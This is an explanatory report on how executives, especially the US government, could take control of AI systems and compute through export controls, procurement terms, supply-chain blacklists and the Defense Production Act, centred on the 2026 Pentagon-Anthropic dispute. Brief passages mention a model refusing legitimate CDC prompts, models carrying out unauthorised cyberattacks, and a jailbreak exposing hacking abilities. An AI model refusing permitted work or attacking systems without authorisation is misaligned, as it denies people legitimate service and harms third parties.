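# How national executives could seize control of AI systems or compute, and how such seizures could be made visible

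## What it means for a government to take control of AI

Private companies, most of them American, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments buy from these companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, and regulate them. A government that feared a war, a rival or the technology itself might also want to command them. The orders would come from the executive (the head of government or state and the ministries and agencies that person directs) rather than the legislature or the courts. The question of how far an executive's power over AI should reach was largely theoretical until June 2026. That month, US officials gave the developer Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

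### What there is to control

An AI system in use depends on model weights, compute, staff and a live service, and a national executive can take control of any one of these without the others. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Staff build the model, secure it and keep it working. The live service is the app, website or programming interface through which customers send requests and get answers.

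Suppose officials leave OpenAI's offices with its newest model on a set of drives. They can run it for a few analysts on a modest number of chips, but serving anything like OpenAI's roughly one billion users takes an enormous number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit) at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to customers and half to research and training. If the officials then occupy a data centre, they also need engineers to run it, and those engineers can resign. Parts fail every day in a large cluster, and without people to replace them, reroute the work and patch the software, the site soon becomes useless for large jobs.

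The company that holds a model's weights often does not own the machines that run it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, commits the company to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by some point in 2029. Epoch AI's records of the largest data centres list SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a direct competitor, as its user. An executive that wanted leverage over Anthropic could therefore put pressure on the companies that own its hardware.

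In June the US government imposed export controls strict enough that Anthropic took both models offline. The government did not need to take the weights or the chips. Anthropic still had its weights, staff and rented machines, but it could no longer sell a service based on those two models.

### Five degrees of control

Control also varies in depth. The deepest form, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, is a single state-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at every kind of mental work. Most government action so far falls far short of that.

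The mildest degree is early or priority access, where officials see or use a model before others do. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design such a scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and one clause bars reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence. The scheme gives the government early knowledge of a model and some influence over who gets access next, but no power to stop its release.

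A government can exercise control over AI through a veto over the release of models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a standing procedure for this, a "release gate" at which regulators use independent tests to decide whether a potentially high-risk model may be released. The veto may also be improvised, as it was in June. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that any scheme that makes release the main checkpoint leaves a gap, because an unreleased model can still leak to an adversary or be misused inside the company. Commercial pressure would also push testers to hurry. She would prefer assessments of each company's most capable models at regular intervals, such as every quarter.

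Direction of use means that the executive decides what a model must do, or for whom. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its technology, and that the Pentagon deemed the company a supply-chain risk when it refused. That designation bars a company's products from covered federal systems and contracts.

An executive can exert control before a model exists by directing its training. It could forbid a training run, as it would by refusing approval under the preapproval system that Belfield sketches, or it could order one and specify what the resulting model should be able and willing to do. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a legal basis in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. If the president used that law to claim the necessary chips for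 a government project, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, and the effect would be close to nationalisation without a change of owner. She adds that lawyers and others dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. This degree of control may leave the fewest outward signs, since training choices affect every later user and few users could trace them back to an official.

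The last form of control is ownership. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a government may nationalise domestic developers, set up its own project, or enter a public-private partnership. Ownership doesn't always give the most control, since a ministry with a small block of shares may have less say than an agency with a veto. Governments also don't always want ownership. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and space launch, and predicts that states will assert control over strategic applications of AI and leave the underlying science alone.

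What a national executive must seize depends on the degree of control it wants. A veto requires control of only the live service. Directing training requires compute and months of cooperation from skilled staff, so it is harder to do quickly or against the company's will.

### Statutes, orders and emergencies

Whether an executive may do any of this depends on the kind of legal instrument it holds. A statute is a law that the legislature passes. In the United States, a bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and most bills also need 60 of 100 Senate votes to end debate. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber, which Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts at 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats won Congress in November 2026 with at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate, well short of what they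 would need to override a veto on their own.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. It can use only powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives him. Order 14409 is typical. It opens by citing the president's existing authority, sets agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days, makes everything subject to applicable law and available funds, and gives no outsider a right to enforce it in court. A later president can cancel such an order with a signature. President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and report their safety test results, lasted until January 2025.

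An emergency declaration is a formal finding by the executive that a crisis exists. In the United States, it mainly activates powers that Congress has already written into various statutes, and the president must name the ones he is using. How far those powers extend depends largely on how loosely Congress worded them, often decades before large AI models existed.

### When control becomes seizure

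An executive seizes control of an AI system or computing facility when it gives itself, without new approval from the legislature, the power to decide how others build, use or withhold it. A seizure can be legal and can leave ownership unchanged. Because legality alone cannot show whether a seizure has occurred, it helps to ask who made the decision, under what authority, and who can reverse it.

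In ordinary regulation, the legislature sets a general rule, an agency applies it to every company in the same position, and a company that objects can go to court. A law requiring government approval before an AI system is released would give the executive a real veto, but the legislature would have granted that veto for stated risks and could take it back. In procurement, the government acts as a customer, its authority comes from a contract, and the company can decline the deal. If the company would lose more than the sale by refusing, the government is starting to act as more than a customer.

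Lawful emergency direction is harder to tell apart from seizure because both begin with an official signing an order and a company complying. They differ in authority and reversibility. In lawful emergency direction, the legislature wrote the power for this kind of crisis, with limits, and a court or the legislature can end its use early enough to make a difference. An executive that stretches a power meant for another purpose, or renews it until nobody outside the executive can undo the result, is seizing control, even if its first order was sound.

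These questions do not settle every case. In June executive officials imposed export controls, which restrict what may leave the country, on Fable after one company, Amazon, complained about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that could expose the model's hacking abilities. The same officials could lift the controls, and no court could realistically have heard the matter within 90 minutes. These facts point towards seizure. A defender of the government could reply that Congress wrote export controls to keep dangerous technology from foreign hands, and that a model with a known hole in its safeguards counts as such technology. Whether the episode was a seizure depends on how one resolves this disagreement about authority. Order 14409 is easier to classify because developers may refuse, although the president acted alone there too.

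### Who holds the models and the machines

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing, covers five leading developers in its estimates of who uses AI compute. Its latest figures are for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
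| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Largely SpaceXAI itself |

The intervals are wide, and the order of the top two is uncertain. Ownership is just as concentrated as use. By Epoch AI's count, which does not capture every chip, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

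The largest sites are few and easy to find. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates capacity partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about 80% of its figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin may reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

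An executive seeking control of AI would therefore have only a few companies to deal with. In 2024, Belfield noted that each of the sensitive goods under international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He estimated that governance could focus on five to ten companies. His argument assumes that the best models will keep needing vast compute in a few places, and he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. Published weights also weaken it, because copies of a model can spread around the world within hours and an order to a few firms cannot recall them. Control through a few companies is therefore feasible for the newest closed models and the largest training runs, but much less so for older or open models.

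### Why governments want control, and why others fear it

The most immediate reason is that the models have become dangerous in ways officials can cite. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company's Mythos Preview had changed cybersecurity worldwide and that biological risks might soon follow. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that models have since carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

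War and rivalry give governments another motive to take control of AI. Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, so that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing US Marines. A government that believed this would be unlikely to leave the technology to the market, and in 2024 a US congressional commission on China urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Governments may also step in to stop rivals from stealing the technology. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that it may be impossible to protect model weights from a determined state without government help. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already taking American weights, though this is only a suspicion.

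Another argument for government control is that companies in a race will release unsafe models, and some of the companies now make this argument themselves. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and Amodei has asked Congress to consider letting the government block training runs as well as releases. The accord that AI chiefs signed with Trump in September is voluntary. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large firms could bear the costs and small ones could not. This is a reason to suspect the companies' motives, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. At the other end of the debate, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, regards AI as a weapon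 of mass destruction that no oligarch should hold.

Some people fear state control because of what an executive could do with the models. Amodei worries that a fully automated drone force would not refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do. He also describes surveillance systems that could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from data that the government can lawfully buy. In the extreme case, a small group could use AI to replace the many people whose cooperation a coup once required. Adam Thierer objects on broader grounds in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute. He argues that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management in the name of safety or security, and that the United States should reject them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) discusses the concern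 of countries without frontier developers that the state where a developer is based may withdraw their access.

The June episode also raises a more mundane fear, that officials will act arbitrarily. Amazon took its complaint to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it, but no procedure had assigned him the matter. Earlier that month Amodei, whose company has an obvious interest here, had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that the power covered four specified risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the others) and included protection against political favouritism. Officials stopped Fable and Mythos before any law had set such conditions.

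## Contract terms and blacklists

A government that buys an AI model can shape how people use it by writing the terms of sale. It has more leverage if it can also forbid other customers to deal with a supplier that refuses those terms. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried both methods on Anthropic in 2026.

### The "any lawful use" clause

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. AI companies normally attach a usage policy to their models, which lists things the customer agrees not to do. Hegseth's clause removes that list and leaves the law as the only limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes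 the memorandum and sets out the undisputed facts of the conflict that followed.

The department's own lawyers would initially decide what is lawful, and few outsiders could challenge them on classified work. The uses that such a contract permits also change with the law. If the executive adopts a looser reading of a surveillance statute, the contract permits more uses of the model without renegotiation.

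The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for such a clause since autumn 2025, in talks about putting its model Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic already gave military users more freedom than the public, including for offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was never written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

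The first is mostly a claim about the product, and a manufacturer usually knows better than its customer where a product fails. The second is partly a claim about what the law should forbid, and an AI company has no special standing on that question.

The two limits the Pentagon wanted removed were only promises. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them.

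### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Two statutes let the defense secretary exclude a supplier. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, grew out of a 2010 provision that Congress passed because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left Pentagon systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the likely attackers. The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and has looser wording. The table sets out the main terms as the California order and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describe them.

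| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of the agency, here the defense secretary |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a covered technology product |
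| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two points |
| Notice and procedure | Consultation with procurement officials, an intelligence risk assessment and notice to congressional committees; no prior hearing for the supplier | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |

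Neither law lets the secretary bar a defence contractor from doing unrelated business with the supplier. Section 3252 lets him exclude the supplier from sensitive systems and the technology that goes into them. Under FASCSA, a standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from providing or using the banned product "as part of the performance of the contract".

Contractors cannot easily tell what that phrase covers. A company's payroll software might use Claude, or its engineers might rely on a third-party tool that includes it. Contracting officers have sent defence firms varying requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. Firms must therefore trace indirect uses as well as direct ones, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises. Some may find it cheaper to remove Claude altogether, so the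 ban can have effects well beyond the federal work it formally covers.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, any other agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

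Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying he could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months' grace for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated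 work, such as writing their advertisements.

Agencies treated the president's post as an instruction. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were ordered to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. Some of these agencies have nothing to do with weapons or intelligence, and section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over them.

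The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed determinations under both laws on 3 March. Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

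### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It challenged the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending all the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal.

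Her injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war, as the United States was then fighting Iran. The court agreed to expedite the case and heard argument on 19 May. The Pentagon's own ban thus stayed in force while the wider orders were on hold.

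On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, mainly on the ground of retaliation for speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it spoke on a protected matter, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have acted the same way without the speech.

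Judge Lin relied largely on what officials had written to determine their motive. Michael's memorandum blamed the growing risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth's post attacked its "arrogance" and its rhetoric. The usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She also thought that officials would not have told Anthropic a deal was close if they had truly feared sabotage.

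Her second ground was that Anthropic had no chance to respond before it was punished. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that it could do neither. A deployed model does not change on its own, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before use. A short exchange of letters could have cleared this up. The government's lawyers dropped the claim and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model, which left distrust of the company as the only reason specific to Anthropic.

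The judge also held that a company openly enforcing a contract is not an "adversary" under section 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to issue his order to contractors. She rejected a claim that the president had breached the separation of powers.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to include training a model so that it declines certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break with Anthropic instead of reviewing Claude system by system, and that he could act first and hear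 the company's response later.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so applies only to deceptive or subversive acts. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

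The two courts conflict on retaliation but not on the statutes, because the wording differs and the majority said that it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions about bad motive. The majority found that the Pentagon removed Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and pointed out that the department had tolerated years of the company's advocacy. The dates partly support this, because Hegseth had tied the penalty to the clause on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the dispute had been in the newspapers since January, and Michael's memorandum lists press hostility among the reasons. The majority's finding plausibly explains why Claude was removed from Pentagon work. It cannot explain an order covering every other agency and every contractor's private business, though that order was not before the court.

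Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later, seventeen former national security officials backed the request, calling the process a sham in which the conclusion came first and the reasons followed (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major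 cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the petition was still pending and the FASCSA ban remained in force.

### Should a vendor decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is that armed forces depend on their equipment when they plan, and a supplier that keeps a say over its use can upset those plans at the worst moment. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they offered, a commander could reasonably find it unacceptable. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael put the point more bluntly in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said that the department's supply chain is full of weapons developers, and that software they may not use for weapons is a risk to it.

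A democratic version of the argument is that voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary, but do not elect Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor taking on critical work and then reserving control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic offered to decline the business, and Amodei repeatedly proposed to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one that set no limits. The limits were known in advance and applied to two categories of use, so they did not let the company approve or reject individual missions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any approval role beyond its usage policy.

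An earlier incident gives the Pentagon's worry some support. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But restrictions trained into a model can interfere with legitimate government work even when nobody intends it. This is a good reason for the government to test models, keep a second supplier and buy from someone else if necessary. Anthropic did not dispute the government's power to do any of these things, and none of them requires punishing the company's other customers for staying.

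### What the executive gained

Anthropic kept both limits, so the Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms. In September the department said that it had stopped using the company's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a military platform that the data company Palantir supplies. On CNBC, Michael said only that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses. American forces had relied on Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the government kept seeking to work with the company, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy its Mythos model.

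The blacklist did not do Anthropic severe harm either. The company had told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. The full set of measures might still have done serious damage, since Judge Lin had suspended the broadest parts within a month.

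Other suppliers were more willing to accept the executive's terms. Within hours of the break on 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that it said included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a note to staff as "safety theater". Google's and SpaceXAI's models were already on their way into GenAI.mil. Hegseth had told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns, so the blacklist probably does not explain why the others accepted the terms. It is more likely to affect the next supplier that wants to refuse. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior finding, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model on work for the Food and Drug Administration,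 which has no part in the dispute.

The September ruling may matter more than any of these contracts. The National Law Review reads it as allowing the government to designate a software company because the company can cut off a customer who does not pay, or can push out updates. Almost every cloud service can do both. A secretary would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority accepted brief findings from Hegseth on both points.

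Such a power affects some suppliers more than others. Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing because most of its customers were beyond the Pentagon's reach and a judge acted within 17 days of its suit. A smaller developer that sells mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its income under the FASCSA ban alone, which no court has suspended, so it would have good reason to sign any clause the Pentagon proposed.

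## Compelled orders under the Defense Production Act

By blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon forced itself to give up Claude. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which might have let him keep the model without Anthropic's limits. Congress passed the Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the president could get steel, machinery and factory time for the armed forces ahead of civilian buyers. The president can use its main powers without a declaration of war or emergency, as long as he deems an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

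Congress has widened the legal meaning of "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act* for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising industries they favour. Recent practice supports him. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarises a presidential finding that oil production and refining are essential to national defence, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money from the Act going to a pipeline that would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. With so broad a definition, the government could easily treat a frontier AI model as a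 matter of national defence too.

The president seldom signs individual orders himself. A 2012 executive order divides the powers among departments. The Commerce Department has most industrial goods and services, which would include chips and computing time, and it lets the Pentagon place its own priority orders. Energy powers are assigned separately. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reported in September that a change lets the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers independently of each other. A large data centre cannot run without power, so officials with no responsibility for AI could still affect who gets computing time.

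### Five powers

Title I of the Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the government force a company to supply goods or services. Title III provides funding, and Title VII lets the government collect information.

| Power | What triggers it | What a company must do | Penalty for wilful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (Title I) | The president or his delegate deems it necessary or appropriate for national defence | Fill the rated order ahead of all unrated ones | A fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
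| Compelled acceptance (Title I) | The same, plus a finding that the company is capable of the work | Take the contract and perform it | The same |
| Allocation (Title I) | The same; controlling a material across the whole market takes two further findings | Reserve, supply or withhold goods and capacity as directed | The same |
| Funding (Title III) | A determination that a product is essential and that industry will not supply enough of it in time | Nothing, unless it takes the money | None |
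| Information (Title VII) | The government needs facts to administer the Act or assess an industry | Answer questions, keep records and open its books | The same as for Title I |

Officials turn a purchase into a rated order by adding a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the Act's regulations. Orders rated DX take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over unrated orders. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order, although emergency orders can carry much shorter deadlines. A supplier that needs goods or services from other companies to fill a rated order must place rated orders with them. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with Anthropic for more Claude capacity than Anthropic had, Anthropic would have to pass the rating on to Amazon or whichever company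 owned the machines.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the power to prioritise government orders the Act's workhorse. The government uses this power regularly in defence procurement, including for software and IT services, and nobody seriously disputes that it could require a company to fill government orders for an AI model first.

Compelled acceptance goes further because it can force a company to serve a customer it has already turned down. Allocation goes further still, letting the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems necessary or appropriate. Commerce's regulations describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived, a directive tells it to do or stop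 doing something, and an allotment caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use. An allotment could, for example, limit the number of chips that anyone may use to train large models.

The government has seldom used its allocation power. During the Korean War it rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the coronavirus pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic needs. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who has written on the Act, found little other use since the 1950s. Courts have therefore had few chances to set limits on the power.

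Under the Act, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship to civilian buyers. This restraint may protect AI users less than it seems to, because it covers only materials. Chips are plainly materials, but rented computing time looks more like a service, and access to a model certainly does.

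Title III lets the government persuade companies by lending to them, guaranteeing their loans, and buying their products or committing to buy them. The government must normally notify Congress and wait 30 days before its support for any one shortfall exceeds $50 million. The president can waive several of these requirements, as he did for oil. An AI company can decline the money, so Title III gives the executive control only over firms that accept the conditions to get the funds.

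Title II of the original Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. An official who wants to take a data centre or a copy of a model's weights as government property must therefore rely on another law. The Act can still give the government the use of a facility, and for a month of urgent work, that may serve as well as ownership.

### When a company may refuse

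Under Commerce's rules (15 CFR 700.13), a company must accept every rated order unless an exception applies, and it may not charge the government more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable civilian order. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may cite earlier rated orders of equal or higher rank as a reason for delay, but not commitments to ordinary customers.

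Some refusals are at the company's discretion, provided that it treats its customers alike. An AI developer could make use of three of them:

- The buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item that the company does not supply or a service that it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

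On a plain reading, the last two would let a developer that sells answers through a programming interface reject a rated order for its model weights or its unreleased models. It does not supply the weights to anyone, and it keeps the unreleased models for internal use.

All of these protections apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, can therefore remove a ground for refusal by issuing a direction. A company in a serious dispute with the White House would have to rely on the statute and the Constitution, because the regulation would protect it only as long as the executive wished.

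The maximum fine would be trivial for a leading AI developer. The threat of prison might do more to deter individuals from refusing, but prosecutors would have to prove that they acted wilfully. The government's most useful remedy is probably a civil injunction, since a judge could then hold a company in contempt for each further day of refusal.

### A rated order for 60,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, and customers have booked 90,000 of them for the coming month. The Pentagon places a rated order for 60,000 chips for 30 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. The company assigns its 10,000 idle chips first and has to take the other 50,000 from customers, who are left with 40,000 of the 90,000 they booked.

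If the company cut every booking by the same proportion, each customer would get about 44% of what it had reserved, so a start-up that had booked 900 chips would receive 400. But the rules only require unrated work to give way when a rated order would otherwise be late, and the company can choose whose work to cut. It might protect its largest account, its most profitable one or its own researchers. A customer keeps its full booking if that booking is itself a rated order of equal rank and was placed earlier. If a defence contractor held 5,000 of the 90,000 booked chips under such an order, the other customers would have 35,000 chips to cover bookings of 85,000, or about 41% each.

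The executive could use its allocation power to make this choice for the company. A directive from Commerce could name the customers to protect, such as hospitals and banks, or the kind of work to stop first. An official who wanted to hurt a particular AI developer would need either such an order or a cloud company willing to act on a hint.

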